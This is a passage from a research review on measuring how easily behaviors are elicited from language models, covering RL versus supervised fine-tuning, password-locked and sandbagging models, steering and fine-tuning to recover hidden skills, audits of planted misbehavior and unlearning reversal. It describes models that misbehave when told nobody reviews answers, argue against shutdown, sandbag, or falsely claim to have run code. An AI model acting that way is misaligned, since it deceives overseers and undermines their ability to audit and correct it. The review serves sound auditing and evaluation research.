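When Morris and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, 13 parameters brought the GSM8K score to only 83 percent and 120 parameters to 84 percent. They estimate that supervised updates have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The model, test and adapter were the same, so anyone reporting how many parameters it takes to elicit a behavior also has to name the training signal.

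Morris and colleagues explain the difference by what each method trains a model to learn. A worked solution shows how to solve the problem, but it also contains one person's wording and layout, and nothing marks which parts matter. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict all of it. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. Features unrelated to correctness vary from sample to sample, so their effects tend to cancel out.

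*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* provides direct evidence for part of this explanation. Its experiments trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with both methods, and each method raised accuracy from 77 percent to about 94 or 95 percent. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits of information specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the other adapter stored about 57 bits.

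The source of the training text could also explain the gap. The supervised runs trained on solutions that the model had not written, while reinforcement learning always trains on the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. If it needed updates as small as those in reinforcement learning, the source of the text would matter more than the choice of training method.

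Reinforcement learning is not always the more efficient method. In another experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, some training questions asked for random two-digit codes that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in these codes, but reinforcement learning stored none. Even for a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model guessed correctly at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts, so it almost never earned a reward. Rewards can efficiently bring out a behavior that the model already produces fairly often, but an arbitrary fact is much easier to teach with examples than to find by trial and error.

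### Whether the models had seen the test problems

A small update might also bring out memorized answers instead of a skill. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have contained problems similar to those in the tests, which could help explain its advantage over Llama. All the benchmarks in the table above are older than Qwen2.5, so their results can't rule this out.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and co-workers (2025) tested for memorization by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asking it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in about 55 percent of cases, compared with about 4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, it reproduced none. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in the pretraining data, but it doesn't show how much of any improvement from training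 is due to remembered answers. Wu and co-workers also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards improved performance on these, but training with random rewards, which had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score, did not.

Testing on newer competitions is another way to check for memorization. In the Tina study, Wang and colleagues retested five models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model. On average, the five models scored 8.7 points higher than the starting model on the 2024 AIME and 4.7 points higher on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the starting model's release. The two gains differ by only about one problem in 30, which is too little to show that memorization played a part.

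The safest reading of the 13-parameter result is therefore that a tiny update brings out high scores on these benchmarks. Showing that it brings out mathematical reasoning would require repeating the experiment on problems written after the model was trained.

### A thousand demonstrations, 29 or a single problem

Supervised fine-tuning can also use very few examples, although these runs usually change many more parameters. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and co-workers selected about 800 hard mathematics problems from a very large pool, along with carefully chosen step-by-step solutions. After fine-tuning on them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than half of the 2024 AIME problems, up from about one in six. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, solved only about one in ten after fine-tuning on the same examples.

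This comparison uses the same examples and model size, so it supports the researchers' view that the newer model already had most of the necessary knowledge. The two models also had different post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The figure of 800 examples does not include the filtering, which relied on other strong models.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1 were enough to make the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct much better at reasoning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions fell, meaning they became better at predicting such texts. A measure based on loss, such as the EDL of Donoway and colleagues, would register learning in these smaller models even though they never reached a useful performance threshold.

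The larger model's advantage is unlikely to come from having more weights to train, because an adapter with 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters still produced substantial gains in the 32-billion-parameter model. But the 29 long solutions contain much more data than the 26-byte update. If each has 5,000 tokens and the model can encode them at half a bit per token, they take up about 9 kilobytes, roughly 350 times as much.

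In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and co-workers (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems. The model soon solved the training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept improving for hundreds of steps afterward.

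Much of this improvement came from format. Rewarding the model for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not the answer was correct, was enough to reach about 65 percent, which leaves about 9 of the 38 points for everything else. The experiment also used MATH-500 and a Qwen model, the combination for which Wu and co-workers found the strongest signs of memorization.

The run used only one distinct problem, but it required many sampled answers. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, so the model wrote 1,024 answers per step, or about a million in 1,000 steps. To pick the problem, they had first trained a model on the whole set and ranked the problems by how much its accuracy on each one varied. Other problems also worked, so this search may not have been essential, but they used it to find their best result.

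### Random changes to pretrained weights

RandOpt, the method in Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026), changes a model's weights without using gradients. It makes thousands of copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. It then tests all the copies on a small set of problems, keeps the best ones and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With 5,000 copies and 50 voters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on mathematics, programming, story and chemistry tasks. However, most of the reinforcement learning models answered each question only once, and voting improved them too.

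Gan and Isola infer that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, slightly different sets of weights that are each better at some tasks and worse at others. To measure this, they define the solution density at a margin m as the probability that a random change raises a model's score by at least m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the score, θ is the pretrained weights, and ε is the random change. This δ is a probability, not the performance threshold. In the Qwen2.5 family, the density rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

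Gan and Isola's most important control for claims about pretraining was to apply RandOpt to networks that had not been pretrained. Scores stayed near zero at every size. RandOpt also failed with GPT-2, a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion parameters. Pretraining also mattered in a toy experiment, where they trained a small network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines, then made small random changes to its weights. The altered networks continued a new line in many different ways, some of them correct. Without pretraining, changes of the same size had almost no effect on the output.

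Some of the gains are superficial. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola separated answers that had been wrong from right answers that the automatic checker had rejected because of their format. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fixing the format added 19.0 points and correcting wrong answers added 12.3.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They left the weights alone and instead added a fixed random preference for some tokens over others to the scores from each copy's last layer. Selection and voting worked as before. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Random changes to the weights reached 74.7 percent with the same number of copies and voters.

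They also tried ordinary random sampling with a majority vote over 50 answers, without selecting any copies:

| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | One answer | Vote over ordinary samples | Vote over copies with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% |

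For this model, voting accounts for most of the improvement on the three mathematics tests. Selection adds more in chemistry and for weaker models, where it removes unreliable voters. Dufour and colleagues do not deny that specialists may exist near the pretrained weights, but the gains can't prove it, because a model with unchanged weights achieves nearly the same gains. The results still show that the behavior is easy to elicit. Doing so mostly requires sampling 50 answers per question, as in pass@k but with a vote in place of an automatic check.

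### What a tiny update can and cannot show

If a model can solve grade-school word problems only after a 26-byte update, almost everything it uses must come from the frozen weights, because 26 bytes can't hold the English, arithmetic and planning the problems require. This holds no matter how long the training took, since the finished update still contains at most 208 bits.

The argument gets weaker as adapters grow. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that an adapter stores about as much on a network with random weights as on a pretrained one, as long as training can also adjust the overall scale of the output scores. An ordinary LoRA adapter with 9 million parameters could hold roughly 18 million bits, enough for a great deal of new material.

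A simple update can also add new material. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer and added it to the network's internal state for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this matched LoRA with about one hundredth of the parameters. Because the vectors are the same for every input, the frozen network has to compute any difference between its answers to two questions. The result is therefore good evidence for elicitation on ordinary tasks. But the same method also learned an arbitrary lookup table of words as well as LoRA did, and pretraining can't have supplied that table. The vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B contain about 43,000 numbers, which is easily enough to store such a table. Gröger and colleagues therefore count a capacity as already present only if the gain carries over to inputs outside the training data.

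The size of an update is also a poor guide to the work of finding it:

| Experiment | Size of the change | Distinct examples | Answers the model wrote during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 parameters, GSM8K | 26 bytes | about 7,500 | 90,000 per run |
| Random changes, 5,000 copies | about 50 bytes | 200 | 1 million |
| One training problem | all 1.5 billion weights | 1 | 1,024 per step |

The 90,000 answers come from three passes through the dataset with four answers per problem. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so finding the best setting for one adapter size took about 1.9 million answers. Anyone who has the pretrained model and the random number generator needs only the list of winning copies to reproduce the random changes. Naming one copy out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and naming 50 takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Producing that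 list required testing every copy on 200 problems.

The one-problem experiment instead limits outside information about mathematics to one problem and its answer. The rewards add none, because they follow from comparing the model's attempts with that answer. Someone with the same model, software and random seed could repeat the run from a few hundred bits of data. The same is true of AlphaZero, so this doesn't show that the skill was already in the weights. Unlike the 13-parameter run, the one-problem run could change 1.5 billion weights, which left room to store whatever the model learned during training. Repeating it with a 26-byte adapter would test whether training on the single problem brings out existing skills or develops new ones through practice.

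## Tests on models with a deliberately hidden behavior

Nobody has an independent record of what a pretrained model contains, so it is hard to check whether a low elicitation cost means that a behavior was already there. The measure could be wrong if a behavior is present but hard to elicit, or absent but easy to teach. Researchers can count these errors only if they know what is in the model, so they train models to have a particular hidden property and then try to find it without using what they know. They call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

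### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced a design that later studies still use. A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly if it doesn't. To build one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on two kinds of examples:

D_lock = {(x, y) : y from the weak model} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y from the strong model}

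Here x is a problem and y an answer to it. For programming, the strong answers came from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and the weak ones from a model with 1 billion. The password was an ordinary sentence asking the reader to be careful with the problem. In 80 percent of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would not give strong answers in response to just any odd sentence.

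Researchers can use the password to confirm that a model has the skill, but anyone without the password sees only the weaker performance. Greenblatt and colleagues then tested how much of the hidden performance an evaluator could recover without the password. They fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, mostly from sources other than the strong model.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. The two results look more alike when measured in bits. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits on average, so 300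 answers carry at most 600 bits. A single 300-token program also carries 600 bits if the model needs 2 bits to encode each token.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

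### Unlocking one skill with examples of another

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, or a single difficulty level, performance returned across all areas and levels. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one skill helped restore the other. On MMLU, transfer varied by subject.

This mostly held even when each area had its own password, which is more surprising because nothing in the training data linked the locks. The evidence is a little weaker here because separate passwords produced poorer locks, with models doing better without the password and worse with it. Still, the elicitation cost of a skill evidently depends on what an evaluator has already elicited. After eliciting mathematics, an evaluator may need very little extra work to elicit programming, so adding up the costs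 of separate skills can overstate the total.

Locking also generalized across areas. When the researchers left one area out of the locking data, the model still performed badly there, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as usual.

### Where reinforcement learning failed

If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognize a correct answer, they can try reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues mainly used expert iteration and iterated DPO. In expert iteration, the model writes 640 answers, trains on the best 64 and repeats this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers. Iterated DPO compares pairs of answers to the same problem and makes the better one more likely.

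Both recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in critiques of faulty code, provided that the locked model's initial visible answers were good enough. They failed mainly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved the problems. It therefore rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In the extreme case, a model locked to produce random tokens gave no useful answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

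Because the skill was certainly present, these failures show that a failed reinforcement learning run is poor evidence that a skill is absent when the model starts with almost no successes. Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations solved the problem in some cases, and often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

### Unlocking a model with weak answers

One result suggests caution about these low elicitation costs. As a sanity check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which should have left them weak, but their scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

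The team found a much larger effect in mathematics when they trained a locked model on just two weak answers for 200 passes. Adding random noise to the weights did not have this effect, and training on many different weak answers reduced it. The effect appeared in models specialized in mathematics but not in one trained to solve programming problems, and it was larger when the weak model was closer in ability to the strong one. The researchers can only partly explain the effect. A weak answer contains some tokens that the strong behavior predicts better, so memorizing the answer can favor that behavior. Excluding those tokens from training roughly halved the effect.

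Two poor answers can't teach a model to do better than those answers, so this result is unusually clean evidence that training can bring out a skill without supplying it. It also shows that training can remove a lock for reasons that have little to do with the content of the examples. If a hidden behavior takes little training to elicit, that may therefore partly reflect a fragile lock. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that the effect of poor answers explains only a small part of their main results, since it is much smaller than the effect of good demonstrations and is strongest with four times as many passes through the data.

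### A more robust way to hide a skill

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking to build models that are harder to unlock. This method trains a network to divert its internal activity from the path that would lead to the hidden behavior. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (here, adding a chosen vector to the network's internal activity).

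On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods appeared to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

Their finding about steering has not held up for password locks. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, steered the models differently. They first find a direction v in the network's internal activity h that separates good performance from deliberately poor performance. Then they replace the component along that direction with its value t* during good performance:

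h → h − (h · v)v + t*v

In 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. In three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99, 94 and 44 percent.

This seems to be because a password lock works like a switch. In one model, the component's value was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed low until the value had moved about 61 percent of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero recovered only 26 percent of the hidden performance. A researcher who tried only weak steering would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the skill was absent.

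The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite fair, though, because Le and colleagues found the direction and the target value for a password-locked model by recording its activity with the password present. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, but an evaluator without the password would need another source of good performance to record. Their method needs few examples and little computing power only when the evaluator already has access to the unlocked behavior.

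Circuit-broken models also resisted this method, because they divert their activity again later in the computation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier case, in which a prompt tells the model to answer badly. Switching off a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, recovered some of the suppressed performance and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

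### The cost depends on how the behavior was hidden

All these skills were present, yet the cost of bringing them out differed a great deal:

| How researchers hid the skill | Task | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock, added by fine-tuning | Programming, mathematics | Often a single good demonstration |
| Password lock, added by fine-tuning | Multiple choice | Prompting, or fine-tuning on a few hundred answers |
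| Password lock, present from the start of training | Chains of simple functions | Two to four times as many examples as a lock added later |
| Circuit-breaking | Multiple choice | Prompting |
| Circuit-breaking | Programming | Only fine-tuning |

The third row comes from a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues. They trained networks with 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some networks learned the functions first and got a password lock afterward, while others trained on locked data from the beginning. Unlocking the second group took more examples, but still a small number.

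Le and colleagues provide further evidence that the cost of eliciting a behavior depends on how it was hidden. A direction they found using grade-school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. But the direction differed between models made to perform badly by a prompt, by a password lock and by reinforcement learning, and a direction from one kind of model did not work on another.

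Elicitation cost includes both getting past whatever keeps a behavior from appearing and bringing out the behavior itself. A high cost can therefore mean that a model contains little of the behavior or that something suppresses it well.

### Training a random fraction of the parameters

Password locks test whether a behavior that is present has a low elicitation cost. Testing whether an absent behavior has a higher one requires comparable models without the behavior. Kane and colleagues added these controls and studied tendencies instead of capabilities. For example, any modern chatbot can flatter a user, but testers need to know whether it is inclined to do so in situations they haven't thought of.

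Their method is limited-parameter fine-tuning. An auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior and trains the model on them, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, usually those of a LoRA adapter. In most of the experiments, training lasts 100 steps. Every few steps, the model answers a fixed set of new prompts, and another language model scores how strongly each answer shows the behavior. The result is the recovered elicitability:

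R = (score when training a fraction p) / (score when training all the parameters)

The auditor then repeats the procedure on controls. A control model is a similar model that is believed to lack the behavior and is trained on the same examples. A control behavior is one that the suspect model is not believed to have. If the suspect model learns the suspected behavior with fewer parameters than the controls need, Kane and colleagues take this as a sign that it already had the tendency.

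The comparison works only when the fraction p is intermediate. If p is very small, neither the suspect nor the control learns anything, so both score near zero. If p is large, a few hundred blatant examples can teach the behavior to either model.

As a made-up example, suppose both models follow the logistic curve that Donoway and co-workers found for randomly chosen parameters, R / (1 − R) = (p / p₅₀)ᵏ, with k = 2. The suspect recovers half the behavior at 5 percent of the parameters (its p₅₀), and the control at 20 percent.

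| Parameters trained | Suspect | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 point |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 4 points |

The measured gap in R must disappear at 100 percent, because at that point R is a score divided by itself. The raw scores don't have this problem, so it is safer to check them too.

### Five models and their controls

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved when its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. The five behaviors were agreeing with flawed reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping partway through a task, arguing against shutting down AI systems, and recommending short-term pleasures over better long-term choices.

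In one training example, a user who has not exercised for 12 years plans to run a marathon next month and asks which hotel to book. The model warns of the danger if the system prompt mentions that auditors check the answers, but recommends a hotel near the starting line if the prompt indicates that the answers go straight to the user.

Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the models with the hidden behavior from their controls. Some began the model's response with the start of a confession, and others had the model continue a report about an assistant with the behavior. These attacks mostly tested whether a model would describe its behavior, not whether it would misbehave. An auditor who thought to write in the system prompt that nobody would review the answers could have found the behavior without training the model. The method's advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess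 the trigger.

The fine-tuning test used 450 examples of each behavior without the trigger. With 5 percent of the parameters, the model with the hidden behavior learned to show it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. For most behaviors, the gap was largest between 3 and 10 percent.

They then removed the controls and trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five sets of examples. At 5 percent, four of the models nearly matched their fully trained scores on their own behavior but not on the other four behaviors. This is a stricter test because all five models had the same kind of training with the same trigger. A general weakness from learning to misbehave would have made all the behaviors easier to learn.

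The exception was laziness, the habit of stopping partway through a task. None of the five models, including the one trained to be lazy, learned it well with 5 percent of the parameters. The gap between the lazy model and its control was largest at 10 to 50 percent. Kane and colleagues suspect that the format is responsible, because laziness requires a model to work through a list of 8 to 14 items and stop too early, while the other behaviors change what it writes in ordinary prose. A fraction that works for one behavior may not work for another, so an auditor who tested only 5 percent would have missed laziness.

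### Seven models from AuditBench

The next test used models from *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with planted behaviors that other researchers built for comparing auditing tools. *AuditBench* extends earlier auditing games, in which teams of people tried to find out what a model had learned to hide. Its models had also been trained not to confess to their planted behaviors.

Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these models and kept the seven that met two criteria they had fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behavior in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and had to do so far more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it was built from.

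The fine-tuning examples were related to each planted behavior but not identical to it. One of the models invents citations when users ask for sources on AI safety. The 200 examples used to test it showed an assistant adding a wrong author to a paper whose correct details were in the prompt. Another model defends the dignity of inanimate objects, and its examples included respectful treatment of old laptops on their way to a recycling plant.

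All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10 to 20 percent of the adapter's parameters. An auditor may therefore need only a rough idea of the behavior. But the researchers had excluded six other models because their behaviors, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russian interests, appeared too rarely or too faintly. The result therefore applies only to behaviors that are strong once triggered, and subtle ones may be harder to detect.

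### Behaviors that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tested two behaviors that had arisen in ordinary development. Gemma3-27b-it, a model from Google, tends to express distress when it fails at a problem over several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run, as Chowdhury and colleagues had found in their search for prompts. The researchers trained each model on its known behavior and on two control behaviors. With 5 percent of the adapter's parameters, the recovered elicitability was:

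| Model | Known behavior | Control behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27b-it | Distress: 0.89 | Answering in Greek: 0.00; mentioning birds constantly: 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Fabricated code execution: 0.64 | Lashing out in anger: 0.00; recommending hard drugs: 0.00 |

The Gemma ratio is inflated because the model already scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any training, compared with zero for the two controls. Training 5 percent of the parameters raised the distress score to 35, and training all of them raised it to 39, so the ratio started at 15/39, or 0.38. The performance gap recovered, which subtracts the starting score, is (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or 0.83. When all the parameters were trained, the score peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell. Measured against that peak, the share recovered is 0.43. This is still far above the controls, but the result depends heavily on which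 full-training score is used in the denominator.

Gemma also learned distress with fewer parameters than two other models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. It needed 15 to 25 percent of the parameters to match its fully trained score in that comparison, compared with 5 percent in the other experiment. Both experiments separate distress in Gemma from the controls, but the exact fraction is evidently not a stable property of the model.

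The starting score is not a problem for the Qwen result, because the model scored at most 1 on all three behaviors before training. Anger first appeared at 10 percent of the parameters, with a ratio of 0.24, and drug recommendations at 15 percent, with a ratio of 0.11. The order matches the results of the prompt search, which found no prompts for these two behaviors in roughly a million attempts each. This agreement between two very different methods is the best evidence that the test can detect natural tendencies.

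The gap could have other explanations, however. Developers train chatbots to be polite and to avoid harmful advice, which may make anger and drug recommendations harder to elicit. A false claim about running code also looks much like an ordinary helpful answer, so the model may need to change less to produce one. One model wrote the examples of fabricated execution and another wrote the examples for both controls, so differences in writing style could also have affected how quickly Qwen learned. The five pairs built from Qwen3-8B don't have these problems, because each model and its control trained on the same examples.

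### Measuring a tendency by relative cost

In these experiments, every model can learn the behavior if all the adapter's parameters are trainable, so the number of parameters a model needs is weak evidence by itself that it was already close to the behavior. Even five percent of an adapter for a model of Gemma's size is millions of parameters, far more than the 13 that were enough to raise scores in mathematics. The difference between the suspect model and the control is more informative. If the control needs four times as many parameters to reach the same score on the same examples, the suspect model was closer to the behavior.

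A control removes the need for an absolute budget below which a behavior counts as present. It also cancels some costs unrelated to the tendency, such as learning the format of the examples. With a suitable control, the same kind of measurement can therefore apply to what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

The result depends on the choice of control model. If the control has the same hidden tendency, there will be no gap in cost. If the two models differ in other ways, such as size or general safety training, a gap may appear without any hidden tendency. A relative cost also doesn't show how often the behavior will occur in use, because that depends on how often users provide the trigger.

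Another possibility is that the method detects past training instead of a current tendency. The models with planted behaviors had been trained on many examples of them, and Jain and colleagues found that skills that seem lost can return within a few training steps. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant a behavior, train it away until even the trigger no longer produces it, and then repeat the test. If the model still relearned the behavior faster than its control, the test would be detecting past training that no longer affects what the model does.

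Kane and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They tested only a few behaviors per model and haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behavior. They also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor has to suspect a behavior before collecting examples of it, and the researchers don't know how closely those examples have to match the hidden behavior. Even a successful test doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior.

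### Do planted behaviors stand in for natural ones?

Researchers know what is hidden in these models only because they put it there, usually with a short and narrow round of fine-tuning, so the models may differ from ones with natural hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why natural capabilities might be harder to elicit than theirs. A natural capability may depend on its context in more complicated ways than a password lock, which can be a simple rule. They had also trained the strong behavior directly, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. Finally, the weak model had learned from the strong model's answers, so its attempts may have been more useful for reinforcement learning than those in a natural case would be.

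Later studies confirmed that planting a behavior in a model can leave unnatural traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the original models. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, for example, they pointed to words about baking. An AI agent with access to this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

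In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method affects how easily interpretability tools find a behavior when its strength is held constant. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each habit about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely. One tool identified the habit 41 percent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16 percent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Habits built into a normal stage of post-training were also often harder to find. Contrary to the earlier study's findings, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the traces.

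Planted behaviors can be harder to find than they should be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training can damage a model's general abilities, and that some tools work worse on damaged models. In one published set of 80 models, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's. Retraining the same behaviors with a gentler method repaired much of the damage, and one of the nine tools they tested improved most on the models that had recovered most. Damage could also distort elicitation costs, since some of the fine-tuning might repair the model instead of bringing out the behavior.

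These three studies measured how easily tools can read a behavior from a model's internal activity, not how much fine-tuning it takes to elicit it. They give reason to doubt that elicitation costs carry over from planted to natural behaviors, but they don't show that the costs differ. The limited direct evidence points to a moderate difference. Locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo. Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to fail whenever a prompt suggested an evaluation, with no fixed password, and their method recovered about 99 percent of the model's performance. Gemma's distress and Qwen's false claims about running code are the only natural cases among these experiments, and both fit the pattern from the planted ones.

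Szablewski and colleagues have released their models, so a more direct test is now possible. Researchers could measure how much fine-tuning is needed to elicit the same habit in models trained with each of the seven methods. Similar amounts would make results from planted behaviors easier to trust. If the amounts varied as much as the interpretability results did, a measurement on one model organism would be weak evidence about other models with the same behavior.

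## Tests on models that were made to forget or were never taught

Password-locked models show that a behavior can be present and easy to elicit, but they don't show that a hard-to-elicit behavior is absent. Testing that requires models known to lack something, so researchers compare three kinds: models that learned a subject in pretraining, models that learned it and then went through unlearning, and models whose developers removed the subject from the pretraining data. Unlearning is further training that lowers a model's performance on one subject while trying to preserve everything else. The relearning cost is the amount of training on the subject needed to bring a model to the level of one that never lost it.

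### Same outputs, different histories

The cleanest comparison is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one small network on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's output probabilities in both languages until the two almost matched. They trained a third network, starting from random weights, in the same way.

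All three networks now gave nearly the same outputs, but in 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual network improved much faster than the other two. The network that had started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only one. The pattern was the same when the missing skill was multiplication and division.

This is strong evidence that the amount of training a model needs to relearn something can reflect what it once learned. The networks had the same design and nearly the same outputs, and the random-weights control shows that copying another model doesn't by itself speed up relearning. The result also shows why unlearning often fails, since a model can produce nearly the same outputs as one that never learned the material and still keep much of what it learned.

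### How little training reverses unlearning

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The original model answered 70 percent correctly. Unlearning lowered this to between 24 and 32 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent.

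Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 points for every method that had left the model's general abilities intact. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its score by more than 10 points. But TAR had also damaged the model, whose score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1. A model that can barely write fluent text may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Damage alone doesn't explain the resistance, though, because Che and colleagues restored the biology score to 67 percent in a model that another method had left with a conversation score of 0.13.

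A single training step is unlikely to have taught the model enough biology to gain 25 points. With longer runs, it is harder to tell whether training recovered old knowledge or taught it again.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a count of training steps has no reliable baseline. If a model knows a set of facts again after 500 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast or slow without knowing how long a model that never knew them would take. The training data also contain the answers, so a long enough run will teach them to any model.

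They avoid both problems by splitting the facts into two groups, T and V. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be unrelated, like the years of historical events, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. If unlearning has only suppressed the dates, retraining on T should also bring back V. If it has deleted them, retraining on T can't restore V, because T doesn't contain the dates in V.

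In formal terms, let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. High accuracy on V is possible only if the weights still carry the answers.

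Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They report the recovery rate:

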